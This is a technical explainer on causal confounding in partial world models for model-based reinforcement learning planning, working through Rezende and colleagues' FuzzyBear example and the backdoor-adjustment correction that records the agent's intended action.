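# Causally correct partial world models for model-based planning

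## What is a partial world model, and what does a planner need from it?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe, or what reward it will receive, after given actions. A partial world model makes such predictions but leaves out much of what the agent would observe along the way. For example, it might predict the score at the end of a game without generating any of the screens in between. Planners use both kinds of model to compare courses of action before taking one, and partial models usually require far less computation.

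A partial model can match its training data and still mislead a planner, because the actions in that data can carry information about things the model leaves out. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* and proposed a correction. Understanding the problem and the correction requires only a few ideas from reinforcement learning and causal inference.

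### Agents, policies and planners

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly acts on an environment and learns from the results. For example, an agent might steer a robot through a warehouse. At each step t, it receives an observation yₜ, perhaps a camera image, and a reward, a number measuring how well the task is going. It uses the observation to update its agent state sₜ, an internal summary of what it has observed and done so far. It then picks an action aₜ according to its policy π(aₜ | sₜ), which gives the probability of each action in each agent state. The environment also has a state, but much of it is hidden, since the camera does not show what is behind the shelves. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

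An agent can look for such a policy by trial and error alone. Model-based methods add a world model, learned from records of past experience, and try actions in the model before taking them. The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and some of these take no actions as input. A planner that compares actions needs a model whose predictions depend on the actions it is given. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), conditioning on actions also lets a model focus on futures relevant to a decision instead of on everything that might vary.

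The simplest planner is forward search. Starting from the current state, it lists every available action, every state that could follow each action, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the branches by predicted reward and returns the first action of the best one. The agent takes that action, observes what happens, and then searches again. The number of branches grows exponentially with depth. With 4 actions and 10 possible next states after each, five steps give 40⁵ branches, or about 100 million. Practical planners therefore sample some of the branches, or begin with random action sequences and refine the promising ones.

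All of these methods depend on the model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that planning at the moment of decision inherits the model's errors at every step. Because the planner chooses the option with the highest score, badly overrating a single option is enough to make the agent choose wrongly.

The behaviour policy π is the rule that chose the actions in the training data, and the planning policy ψ is the rule that the planner tries out inside the model. Planning is only useful if ψ can differ from π, so the model has to correctly predict the outcomes of behaviour that may be rare in its data.

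### Three kinds of model

Suppose an agent in state s₀ considers taking actions a₀, a₁ and a₂ in turn, and the planner has to predict y₃, the observation that follows a₂. Rezende and colleagues distinguish several ways to make this prediction.

An autoregressive model generates every observation in order. It computes an internal state h₁ from s₀ and a₀, and generates y₁ from h₁. It then feeds in y₁ and a₁ to get h₂, generates y₂ from h₂, and continues the same way to y₃. For the warehouse robot, the model has to generate two complete camera images just to predict whether the parcel arrives.

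A model "with overshoot" skips the images, so its only inputs after s₀ are the actions. It computes h₁ from s₀ and a₀, h₂ from h₁ and a₁, and h₃ from h₂ and a₂, then predicts y₃ from h₃.

The general partial model lies between the autoregressive model and the model with overshoot. At each step it generates a partial view vₜ, which may be any function of the past observations and actions, and feeds that back in together with the next action. For the robot, vₜ might be a single bit recording whether the aisle ahead is clear. The general model reduces to the autoregressive model when vₜ is the whole observation, and to the model with overshoot when vₜ is empty.

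It makes sense for a model to leave out many details, because generating images takes a lot of computation and most of their content has no bearing on which action to take. Murphy describes how a model of limited capacity, trained to predict images, may also use that capacity on background pixels and neglect a small moving object that matters, because getting the background right reduces the average error more. Leaving images out saves even more computation in search. If the model generates nothing between actions, the five-step search above shrinks from about 100 million branches to 4⁵, or 1,024 action sequences.

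*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known partial model, DeepMind's MuZero. Its model predicts the immediate reward, the value (the total reward to expect from there on) and the policy (the probabilities with which its own search would choose each action). Its internal state does not have to hold enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. At each imagined step, the model updates that state using only the previous state and a hypothetical action, which makes it a model with overshoot. MuZero was not given the rules, but it matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had them, at Go, chess and shogi. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

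Schrittwieser and colleagues made the model's transitions deterministic and left random ones to future work. This is a minor limitation in a board game, because the starting position and the moves determine everything that follows. In a random environment, the agent observes things along the way that nobody could have predicted from the start, and its next action may depend on them.

### Seeing an action and setting it

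Rezende and colleagues remark in a footnote that a model of medical records could learn that leaving hospital raises the probability of being healthy. This may well describe the records accurately, since doctors tend to discharge people who have recovered, but it is useless for choosing actions because discharging patients would not cure them.

Survey data on hospital stays show the same kind of mismatch. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on causal effects, tabulates answers from the 2005 National Health Interview Survey, in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 respondents who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year averaged 2.79, compared with 2.07 for the 90,049 who had not. The difference probably arises because people who go to hospital were less healthy to begin with, not because hospitals make people ill. If so, prior health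 is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action (the hospital stay) and the outcome (later health) and that the comparison does not take into account.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people are ill and 800 are well. The hospital admits 90% of the ill and 5% of the well. A stay raises an ill person's chance of being healthy a month later from 30% to 60%, while a well person's chance is 95% with or without a stay. The records then contain 220 people who were admitted, of whom 146 are healthy a month later, and 780 who were not, of whom 728 are healthy. But if the hospital admitted all 1,000 people, 880 would be healthy a month later, and if it admitted none, 820 would be.

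| Share healthy a month later | Hospital stay | No stay |
|---|---|---|
| Among people who happened to have it | 66% | 93% |
| If everyone had it | 88% | 82% |

The first row gives the observational conditional, p(y | a): the outcomes found among cases where the action happened to be a. The second gives the interventional conditional, p(y | do(a)): the outcomes that follow when someone sets the action to a, regardless of what usually leads to it. The "do" is standard notation in causal inference for setting a variable as opposed to observing it. Writing u for the confounder, the two are

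p(y | a) = Σᵤ p(u | a) p(y | a, u)

p(y | do(a)) = Σᵤ p(u) p(y | a, u)

and they differ only in the weight they give to each value of u. Among the people admitted, 82% were ill, so the observational figure for a stay is mostly a figure about ill people. In the population as a whole 20% are ill, and that is the weight that counts if everyone goes in. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, put the distinction in terms of populations: the observational conditional describes the subgroup in which the action occurred, the interventional one describes everybody after the action.

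*The Experimental Ideal* splits the observed gap into the effect of a hospital stay on those who had one and selection bias, which is the difference in how the two groups would have fared without a stay. In the invented hospital, people with a stay are 27 percentage points less likely to be healthy than people without one. The stay improved the chances of those who had it by about 25 points, and selection bias accounts for minus 52, about twice the size of the benefit.

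A model trained to predict health from hospital stays has learned correctly if it answers 66% and 93%, because those figures minimise its error on the records. Kaddour and colleagues call this reliance on whatever predicts well "a feature, not a bug". Rezende and colleagues stress that a bigger model or more records of the same kind would not solve the problem. If the records contain only stays and outcomes, many combinations of illness, admission rule and treatment effect would produce the same table.

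The records can be enough if they also include the information on which admissions were decided. Suppose a nurse examines each arrival and writes a grade on the chart, and the admissions desk decides from the grade alone, perhaps with some chance variation in which beds are free. Among patients with the same grade, knowing who got a bed then reveals nothing further about who was more ill. The grade is a backdoor variable, usually written z, which means a recorded variable that, once known, makes the action uninformative about the confounder. An analyst can then recover the interventional conditional by comparing patients within each grade and averaging across grades, provided that each grade includes both admitted and unadmitted patients. For an agent, the corresponding z is a variable through which the agent state influences the action, with no other path between them.

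### Fixed plans and plans that react

An open-loop plan sets the actions a₀, a₁ and a₂ in turn to values chosen in advance. In a closed-loop plan, later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way. The best first action can differ between the two, even if the model is perfect.

In Murphy's example, an agent makes two moves, each up or down. Moving down first earns 20 whatever the second move is. Moving up first leads, with equal probability, to one of two places. In one, moving up again earns 30 and moving down earns nothing; in the other, these rewards are swapped. A plan that starts with up and fixes both moves in advance therefore earns 15 on average, so the best open-loop plan is to move down first and collect 20. An agent that moves up, sees where it has landed and then chooses its second move earns 30 every time.

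Many planners use fixed lists of actions and compensate by replanning after each real observation. This helps, but it doesn't make the plan itself closed-loop because, as Nuijten and de Vries (2026) explain in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, the planner still scores only fixed continuations when it chooses the first action. In Murphy's example, it goes down immediately and never reaches the fork where looking again would have helped. Nuijten and de Vries give the example of a short route with an obstacle on either the left or the right. "Enter, then left" and "enter, then right" both look risky, so a planner must be able to score "enter, then take whichever side is open" to value the route correctly.

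What a partial model leaves out also limits which plans the planner can compare. Inside the model, a later action can depend only on something the model has generated. If the partial view is empty, the model generates nothing new for later actions to depend on, so the planner can compare only open-loop plans.

### What it means for a model to be causally correct

Rezende and colleagues use "intervention" in a general sense, to mean replacing one part of the process that generates the data and leaving the other parts unchanged. Setting an action to a fixed value is the extreme case, because the action then depends on nothing. Replacing the behaviour policy π with a planning policy ψ is milder, because the agent still chooses its actions based on some information, but by a new rule.

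A model is causally correct with respect to a set of interventions if it remains accurate after every intervention in that set. Let p be the real process and q a model that has learned to match p on the data. The model q is causally correct if, for every intervention ψ in the set, applying ψ to q gives the same predictions as applying ψ to p.

A model can be correct with respect to one set of interventions but not another. For a planner, the relevant interventions are changes of policy. A model of the warehouse that is correct in this sense can still fail when somebody moves the shelves, and Rezende and colleagues say that their correction does not deal with changes to the environment.

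This requirement is stricter than accuracy on fresh data. A model can predict fresh data from the same behaviour policy perfectly and still be wrong about every other policy, just as the hospital records would keep showing 66% and 93% for as long as the admission rule stayed the same. A well-trained autoregressive model meets the stricter requirement because it takes in every observation the policy could have used, so the action carries no further information about them. In the model with overshoot, the missing observations y₁ and y₂ play the same role as the patients' prior health. The behaviour policy used them to choose a₁ and a₂, and they may be related to y₃, but the model does not receive them.

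## How can a model that fits its data perfectly mislead a planner?

Rezende and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a toy environment they call FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy, -0.5 for hugging a grizzly, and 0 for running away. The best policy is to hug every teddy and run from every grizzly, which gives an average reward of 0.5 per visit.

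The agent's world model is a model with overshoot. It predicts the reward r₂ from the starting state s₀ and two actions, a₀ (visit the forest) and a₁ (hug or run), but its inputs don't include which bear the agent meets. Suppose a planner uses this model to score the plan "visit the forest, then hug". The plan fixes the hug in advance, so the agent would hug either bear, and the correct score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

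### How the old policy gets into the prediction

Suppose the training data come from an agent that mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. Most hugs in the data are then of teddies, so the model learns to predict a reward close to 1 for visiting and hugging.

Bayes' rule shows where the old behaviour comes in. Write s for the bear. A perfectly trained model reproduces the rewards that followed each pair of actions in the data:

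p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σₛ p(s | s₀, a₀, a₁) p(r₂ | s, a₁)

The term p(r₂ | s, a₁) is a fact about the environment, namely what a hug earns with a given bear. The term p(s | s₀, a₀, a₁) is the probability that the bear was a teddy or a grizzly, given that the agent went to the forest and then hugged it. By Bayes' rule,

p(s | s₀, a₀, a₁) = p(s | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s) / Σₛ′ p(s′ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s′)

The behaviour policy π appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The more the agent's hugs depended on the bear, the more a hug reveals about the bear. The interventional conditional, which is what the planner needs, has no such term:

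p(r₂ | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σₛ p(s | s₀, a₀) p(r₂ | s, a₁)

Rezende and colleagues give the rewards and the formulas but don't put a number on "mostly" in this example. The calculation here, which is not theirs, assumes that the old agent did the right thing 90% of the time with each kind of bear. In 1,000 visits it would typically meet 500 teddies and hug 450 of them, and meet 500 grizzlies and hug 50. Of the 500 hugs in the data, 90% would go to teddies, so the average reward for a hug would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. The model would therefore predict 0.85 for a plan that is worth 0.25.

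### When the error changes the decision

A second version of the environment, AvoidFuzzyBear, lets the agent stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Staying at home is the best choice, because even the best behavior in the forest averages only 0.5. But the model predicts 0.85 for the forest, so the planner sends the agent there. If the agent then follows the plan and hugs whatever it meets, it averages 0.25. If it looks at the bear and reconsiders, it can average 0.5.

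More generally, if the old agent matched its action to the bear with probability q, the model predicts q − 0.5(1 − q) = 1.5q − 0.5 for hugging. This exceeds 0.6 when q is above 11/15, or about 73%.

| How often past behaviour matched the bear | Predicted reward for "forest, then hug" | Average reward the old agent earned in the forest | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | Forest |
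| 90% | 0.85 | 0.43 | Forest |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.31 | Forest |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 | Home |
| 10% | −0.35 | −0.18 | Home |

The true value of hugging every bear is 0.25 in every row. The planner makes mistakes where the old agent acted well, so as an agent learns to handle bears better, its model becomes more misleading.

Random exploration weakens the effect, but it takes a lot to change the planner's decision. Suppose the agent judges every bear correctly, but replaces a fraction ε of its actions with a coin flip between hugging and running. Its action then matches the bear with probability 1 − ε/2, so more than 8/15 of its actions, about 53%, would have to be coin flips for the planner to stay at home.

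Data from a bad policy cause the opposite error. If the old agent matched the bear only 10% of the time, most of its hugs went to grizzlies, so the model predicts −0.35 for hugging. Running away, which earns 0, then looks like the best action in the forest, although hugging every bear would earn 0.25 on average and hugging only teddies would earn 0.5. This pessimism does no harm in AvoidFuzzyBear, where staying at home is the right choice anyway. But if staying at home earned only 0.1, the planner would choose it and miss the better rewards in the forest. Rezende and colleagues observe that the worse the behaviour policy is, the less the model can help to improve it.

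*CAR-DESPOT* (2023), a paper on robot planning, gives another example of an underestimate. In its simulated grid world, the "up" action has its intended result 72% of the time if the planner sets the action, but a confounder reduces the observed frequency to 19%. A planner relying on the 19% figure would undervalue moving up.

### Which omissions cause the error

According to Rezende and colleagues, any information about the environment that the policy used and the model lacks is a confounder. Strictly, the information must also be related to the outcome. If the old agent had hugged bears only on sunny days, and teddies were equally common in all weather, its hugs would have carried no information about the bear and the model would have predicted 0.25.

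Confounding can affect an agent that learns from its own experience, although *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) argues that such an agent does not face hidden confounders, since it has access to the causes of its own actions. In the paper's example, a hockey player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unhealthy. Each of these conditions holds half the time. A healthy player close to the goal scores with half of their shots, whether they chose to shoot or someone told them to. A coach who can't see the players' health also sees half of all close-range shots go in. But if the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter would score.

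Schulte and Poupart's result applies to predictions that take into account everything that directly influenced the action. The agent in FuzzyBear, like the player, saw the bear before acting, but its partial model, like the coach, receives the action without that observation. An agent that learns from its own experience can therefore still be misled if its model leaves out part of that experience.

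### Longer sequences

The first action a₀ adds no error, because the policy chose it using s₀, which the model also receives, but every later action can. Rezende and colleagues calculate the effect with a two-step recursion, for environments in which the agent observes the full state at each step but the model receives only s₀ and the actions.

Let bᵢ⁻(s) be the probability of state s at step i given the actions before aᵢ, and let bᵢ(s) be the same probability once aᵢ is included. The recursion starts from b₁⁻(s) = p(s | s₀, a₀). At each step, the model in effect revises the probabilities according to how often the old policy took action aᵢ in each state:

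bᵢ(s) = bᵢ⁻(s) π(aᵢ | s) / Σₛ′ bᵢ⁻(s′) π(aᵢ | s′)

It then moves the revised probabilities forward using the dynamics of the environment:

bᵢ₊₁⁻(s) = Σₛ′ bᵢ(s′) p(s | s′, aᵢ)

The predicted reward for action aᵢ is Σₛ bᵢ(s) r(s, aᵢ), and the planner searches for the action sequence with the highest total predicted reward. For a fixed plan, the correct calculation omits the revision and uses bᵢ⁻ throughout. A tracking system makes the same revision when a sensor reading arrives, but here the "reading" is an action the planner has made up.

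This error can build up over repeated choices. Suppose the bear stays where it is and the agent chooses twice whether to hug it. As before, the old agent was right 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent. The model's probability of a teddy is 0.9 after one hug and 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or nearly 0.99, after two, so the predicted reward for the second hug is 0.98. The model predicts a total reward of 1.83 for the two hugs, but the expected reward for hugging an unknown bear twice is only 0.5.

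The error does not always grow. If the agent met a new bear each time, the model would predict 0.85 for every hug. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, analyse systems in which an action on one module affects modules downstream. They show that in linear systems, the connections between modules can amplify, reduce or cancel an initial error of this kind.

### Why more data or a larger network does not help

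With 500 hugs in the data, the average reward for a hug will typically fall within about 0.02 of 0.85, and with 500,000 hugs, within 0.001. More data of the same kind make the estimate more precise, but it converges to 0.85 instead of 0.25.

A larger network doesn't help because training favors the misleading prediction. On the recorded hugs, predicting 0.85 for hugging gives an average squared error of about 0.20, while predicting 0.25 gives 0.56, so training pushes the prediction toward 0.85. Once the agent hugs every bear, predicting 0.85 gives an average squared error of 0.92, while predicting 0.25 gives 0.56. The difference of 0.36 is the square of the gap between the two predictions. Song and Cai prove that even the best possible predictor of the observed data has an error of at least this squared gap under intervention.

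Ramos (2026), in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, examines an extreme case of confounding in which the recorded variables have no effect on the outcome but correlate with an unrecorded cause of it. As the sample grows, the probability that a standard test finds a significant association approaches 1, and an analyst who assumes there is no confounding will mistake the association for an effect. Ramos points out that such findings would tend to replicate, because the association is real.

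As with the hospital's records, more than one environment could have produced the data. A second forest might have only one kind of bear, where each hug earns 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.5 otherwise, purely by chance. If the old agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to hug, its records of actions and rewards would look just like those from FuzzyBear, with hugs on half the visits and an average reward of 0.85 per hug. But in this forest, hugging every bear would also earn 0.85 on average. No method that receives only actions and rewards can tell which forest produced the data.

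Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that two environments can produce identical data and still respond differently to an intervention if the learner does not observe a variable that affected both the actions and the outcomes. Yu also constructs a set of environments in which no amount of passive data guarantees the right choice, but a single informative trial of an action does. For models learned from fixed datasets with an unobserved context, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, call conventional methods "fundamentally inconsistent", which means they do not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data.

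### When the model is harmless

Rezende and colleagues call a partial model "non-causal" if it receives actions but no backdoor variable to account for how the agent chose them. Such a model can still predict correctly in three situations.

The problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment if the starting state includes everything that affects the outcome. When the starting state and the first action determine which bear appears, the agent's response to the bear can't reveal anything further. That bear has probability 1 before the hug, so by Bayes' rule it still has probability 1 afterward, whatever the policy was. But if the starting state leaves out the order of a shuffled deck of cards, a player who turns over the top card learns something new, even though the order was already fixed. If the player's next move depends on that card, the problem returns.

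The model also correctly predicts the old policy's average reward. In the 90% example, the old agent hugged on half its visits and ran on the other half. A simulation that chooses actions at those same rates gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425, which is what the agent earned. The prediction fails when the planner always hugs, because the high average for hugs depended on the old agent running from most of the grizzlies.

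The error disappears if the old behaviour ignored the hidden state. If the agent hugged teddies and grizzlies equally often, π(a₁ | s) is the same for both bears and cancels out of Bayes' rule, leaving the correct 0.25. An experimenter could ensure this by choosing actions at random when collecting data. But Rezende and colleagues note that in a complex environment, a policy that ignores its observations would need an enormous amount of data to explore the interesting states.

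Even with such data, a model with overshoot can evaluate only fixed plans, not the policy of hugging teddies and running from grizzlies, which earns 0.5. A model that also includes a suitable variable from inside the policy can value the forest at up to 0.5, which is still less than the value of staying at home.

### How this differs from inaccuracy on rare actions

World models also make mistakes about actions that rarely appear in their training data. This problem is easy to confuse with confounding, since both arise when a planner departs from the behaviour that produced the data. Yu's theorem treats them separately. An action's effect may be unknown because nobody ever took the action, or because a hidden variable influenced who took it and when.

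Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied rare combinations in *AnyGoal*. They trained world models on expert demonstrations of Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block to a target position. Whenever the agent was far from the block, the expert moved towards it. The models then did badly on a variant where the agent has to avoid the block, although the positions and the movements were each familiar from training. The failures persisted even when the models received the true state instead of images, so missing state information cannot explain them. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such data may largely ignore the action it receives and predict what the expert would have done. The model in FuzzyBear has the opposite fault of inferring too much from the action.

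Methods for detecting poor coverage would miss the error in FuzzyBear. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes training several models and taking disagreement among them as a sign that they have gone beyond their data. But the data include hugs on half of all forest visits, so well-trained models would all predict 0.85.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate check. It estimates a model's error and how well the model's data cover the planner's choices, and new data are collected where coverage is poor. In a simulated tabletop task, decisions that passed the check fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. But the check assumes that the outcomes observed after an action match the outcomes of setting that action. In the 90% example, with home and forest both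 common in the data, it would approve the plan to visit the forest and hug, because coverage is good and the model's predictions fit the data.

New data can fix either problem, but for confounding it matters how the agent behaves while collecting the data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) recommends training the model further on trajectories the planner produces, so that it becomes accurate in the situations the planner's choices lead to. In AvoidFuzzyBear, this works if the agent carries out the planned hug whichever bear it meets. Adding about 360 such hugs to the 500 already in the data would bring the prediction for hugging below 0.6, and the planner would choose to stay at home. But if the agent replans when it sees the bear, it will hug the teddies and run from the grizzlies. The new data will then raise the prediction for hugging further,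 and the planner will keep choosing the forest.

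## How does recording a variable inside the policy remove the error?

The model in FuzzyBear predicts wrongly because it receives the hug as input but not what prompted it. An autoregressive model avoids this error, but it has to generate every observation. A backdoor variable, like the nurse's grade in the hospital example, can remove the error with less computation.

An agent's designers can record such a variable because they wrote the program that turns observations into actions. Researchers who study other people's decisions can seldom count on finding one, since they would have to know what the decisions depended on and somebody would have to have written it down. Rezende and colleagues propose recording a variable inside the agent's program, at a point between the agent state and the action. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, likewise attributes the solution to the designers'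 full control over the agent's computation.

Causal inference also offers a "frontdoor" adjustment, which uses a variable that carries the action's whole effect on the outcome. A set of reading notes on the 2020 paper, titled *Causally Correct Partial Models*, explains that this adjustment can't be used here because the variable would have to be the state of the environment after the action, which the agent never fully observes.

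### Splitting the policy in two

An ordinary policy π(a | s) goes straight from the agent state to an action. The correction puts a recorded variable z in between:

z ~ m(z | s)

a ~ π(a | z)

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". The first rule, m, may use everything in the agent state, while the second may use only z.

One simple choice for z is the intended action, which the agent picks before random exploration may replace it. Many agents already work this way. They carry out the intended action with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε they pick at random among all n available actions, so each unintended action has probability ε/n. Designers can record z without changing such an agent's behaviour, by saving the intended action along with the action taken.

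Suppose that in FuzzyBear the agent's intention matches the bear 90% of the time, and that the agent replaces 10% of its intentions with a coin flip between hugging and running. These numbers are invented, like the earlier 90%, which described the actions themselves. In 1,000 visits to the forest, the records would typically contain:

| Intended action | Executed action | Visits | Share of teddies | Average reward |
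|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | 475 | 90% | 0.85 |
| Hug | Run | 25 | 90% | 0 |
| Run | Hug | 25 | 10% | −0.35 |
| Run | Run | 475 | 10% | 0 |

When the agent intended to hug, 90% of the bears were teddies, whether it then hugged or ran. The intention is therefore evidence about the bear, and once it is known, the executed action adds no further evidence. That makes the intention a backdoor variable. A model that doesn't receive the intention predicts the average reward over all 500 hugs, which is 0.79.

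The split fails if anything other than z influences the final action. For example, a safety override might cancel a hug whenever a sensor detects claws. Every intended hug that was carried out would then be of a teddy, so the model would predict a reward of 1. But a planner that carried out every intended hug, with the override switched off, would average only 0.85.

### From the records to the effect of an action

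Let u stand for the hidden state, in this case the bear. The process that produces the data has one factor for each variable:

p(u) m(z | u) π(a | z) p(y | a, u)

Setting a variable removes its own factor and leaves the others unchanged, a rule that Kaddour and colleagues present as the "truncated factorization". In their example, the season influences both the rain and how long a farmer's sprinkler runs. If somebody sets the sprinkler by hand, the season stops influencing the sprinkler but still influences the rain. Here, setting the action removes π(a | z). Summing over the variables that remain gives

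p(y | do(a)) = Σ_z Σᵤ p(u) m(z | u) p(y | a, u)

This can't yet be computed from the records, because u is not in them. By the product rule, p(u) m(z | u) equals p(z) p(u | z), so

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_z p(z) Σᵤ p(u | z) p(y | a, u)

In the data, the action depended on z alone. Learning the action therefore adds nothing to what z already reveals about u, and p(u | z) equals p(u | z, a):

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_z p(z) Σᵤ p(u | z, a) p(y | a, u)

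The inner sum is now the distribution of outcomes among recorded cases with that z and that a. The hidden state drops out:

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_z p(z) p(y | z, a)

This is the backdoor adjustment formula. For hugging, it gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, the correct value of hugging every bear. The uncorrected model uses the same two averages but weights them by p(z | a). Since 95% of the executed hugs were intended, it gets 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × (−0.35) = 0.79.

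The formula needs records of every combination of z and a that the planner might consider, a requirement called positivity. An agent that never explored would never hug a bear after intending to run, so the third row of the table would be empty, and a neural network's output for that row would be a guess. Rezende and colleagues therefore call some form of exploration "imperative".

Replacing the second half of the policy requires only a small change to the derivation. Instead of removing π(a | z), the intervention puts a new rule ψ(a | z) in its place. The other steps stay the same, and the result is

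p_ψ(y) = Σ_z p(z) Σₐ ψ(a | z) p(y | z, a)

Setting the action to a fixed value is the special case in which ψ ignores z. The formula doesn't contain the old rule π(a | z), so the rate of exploration doesn't affect the answer as long as it is above zero. If the agent replaced half of its intentions, instead of a tenth, with coin flips, the uncorrected prediction for hugging would fall from 0.79 to 0.55, but the four averages in the table would not change.

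### Training the model and running it

Over several steps, the distribution of z depends on what has happened so far. The causal partial model tracks this history in an internal state hₜ, which summarises the starting state s₀, the actions since then and the earlier values of z. The model uses p(zₜ | hₜ) to predict the backdoor variable and p(yₜ | hₜ) to predict the rewards or other outcomes needed for planning.

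While collecting data, the agent draws zₜ from m and then aₜ from π at every step. It saves its state, zₜ, aₜ and the outcome yₜ₊₁. Training starts from a saved state and the action taken there, which together determine h₁. The training program adjusts the two predictors to assign high probability to the recorded y₁ and z₁. It then computes h₂ from h₁, z₁ and a₁, and repeats this for the next step. The first action needs no z because the model receives s₀ itself.

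To simulate a new policy ψ, the planner uses the trained model as follows:

1. Choose a₀ using ψ and the real state s₀, and compute h₁.
2. Predict the outcome y₁ from h₁.
3. Draw z₁ from p(z₁ | h₁).
4. Choose a₁ from ψ(a₁ | h₁, z₁).
5. Compute h₂ from h₁, z₁ and a₁, and continue from step 2 with the next outcome.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because drawing z first keeps the planner's choice from changing the model's estimate of which bear is there. If the planner instead chose to hug and the model then filled in a likely intention, 95% of the simulated hugs would come with an intention to hug, and the prediction would go back to 0.79.

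In symbols, one step of the simulation computes

p_ψ(yₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = Σ_z p(zₜ | hₜ) Σₐ ψ(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) p(yₜ₊₁ | hₜ₊₁)

where hₜ₊₁ is computed from hₜ, zₜ and aₜ. The same trained model can evaluate any such ψ, whereas reweighting the data to match a new policy would mean refitting the model for each one.

The model draws yₜ and zₜ separately, although in reality both depend on what the agent has just observed. A simulated run may therefore pair a reward with an intention that would rarely occur with it. This doesn't bias the expected total reward, because ψ never uses the simulated reward and the expected total is the sum of the expected rewards at each step.

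A real agent can follow ψ even though ψ depends on the model's state h rather than the agent's own state s, because h contains only information the agent also has. In the real forest, the agent would look at the bear and form an intention using m, as before. It would then choose an action based on that intention and its memory of earlier intentions and actions. Only this second half of the policy changes, while m stays fixed.

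### The bears again

In AvoidFuzzyBear, where staying at home earns 0.6, the causal partial model predicts that an agent in the forest will intend to hug half the time and to run half the time.

After an intention to hug, the bear is a teddy with probability 90%, so hugging is worth 0.85. Running is worth 0, so the planner hugs. After an intention to run, that probability is 10%, so hugging is worth −0.35 and the planner runs. The forest is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425, and the planner stays at home.

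An agent that carried out all of its intentions in the real forest would earn exactly 0.425. No policy can average more than 0.5 there, so none could achieve the 0.79 that the uncorrected model predicts for visiting and hugging.

The correction also lets the planner learn from a bad policy. Suppose the agent's intentions matched the bear only 10% of the time. Following them would earn −0.175 per visit on average. But when the agent intended to run, the bear would be a teddy with probability 90%, and when it intended to hug, the bear would be a grizzly with probability 90%. The planner would do the opposite of what the agent intended, and would again value the forest at 0.425. Rezende and colleagues note that reversing intentions can produce a very good simulated policy from a very bad real one.

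Intentions that match the bear between a third and two thirds of the time don't help the planner, because its best response is to hug regardless, for an average reward of 0.25. Outside that range, the value of going into the forest rises linearly, reaching 0.5 when the intentions are always right or always wrong. That is still less than the 0.6 for staying at home, so the planner stays at home however good or bad the old policy was.

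### Why the corrected model matches the real intervention

Rezende and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained causal partial model makes the same prediction as the real intervention for any fixed sequence of actions. The case of three actions shows how the proof works. The planner wants the distribution of y₃ when somebody sets a₀, a₁ and a₂. Splitting this up by the values that z₁ and z₂ might take gives

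p(y₃ | s₀, do(a₀, a₁, a₂)) = Σ p(z₁ | s₀, do(a₀, a₁, a₂)) p(z₂ | s₀, z₁, do(a₀, a₁, a₂)) p(y₃ | s₀, z₁, z₂, do(a₀, a₁, a₂))

where the sum runs over z₁ and z₂. The agent forms z₁ before taking a₁ or a₂, so setting those actions can't change z₁. In the same way, a₂ can't change z₂. Dropping the later actions leaves

Σ p(z₁ | s₀, do(a₀)) p(z₂ | s₀, z₁, do(a₀, a₁)) p(y₃ | s₀, z₁, z₂, do(a₀, a₁, a₂))

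The last step replaces every action that somebody sets with the same action as seen in the data:

Σ p(z₁ | s₀, a₀) p(z₂ | s₀, a₀, z₁, a₁) p(y₃ | s₀, a₀, z₁, a₁, z₂, a₂)

The model learns these three factors as p(z₁ | h₁), p(z₂ | h₂) and p(y₃ | h₃), so its prediction agrees with reality.

The last step needs a justification, because seeing an action and setting it usually give different answers. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the general rule for when seeing can replace setting. The rule uses a diagram of the variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Seeing the action gives the same answer as setting it if the action and the outcome are independent, given the other known variables, once the arrows leaving the action are erased. In the agent's diagram, the only arrow into a₁ comes from z₁, so once z₁ is known, no other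 route connects a₁ to the hidden state that produced it. The same holds for a₂ and z₂, while a₀ depends on the hidden state only through s₀.

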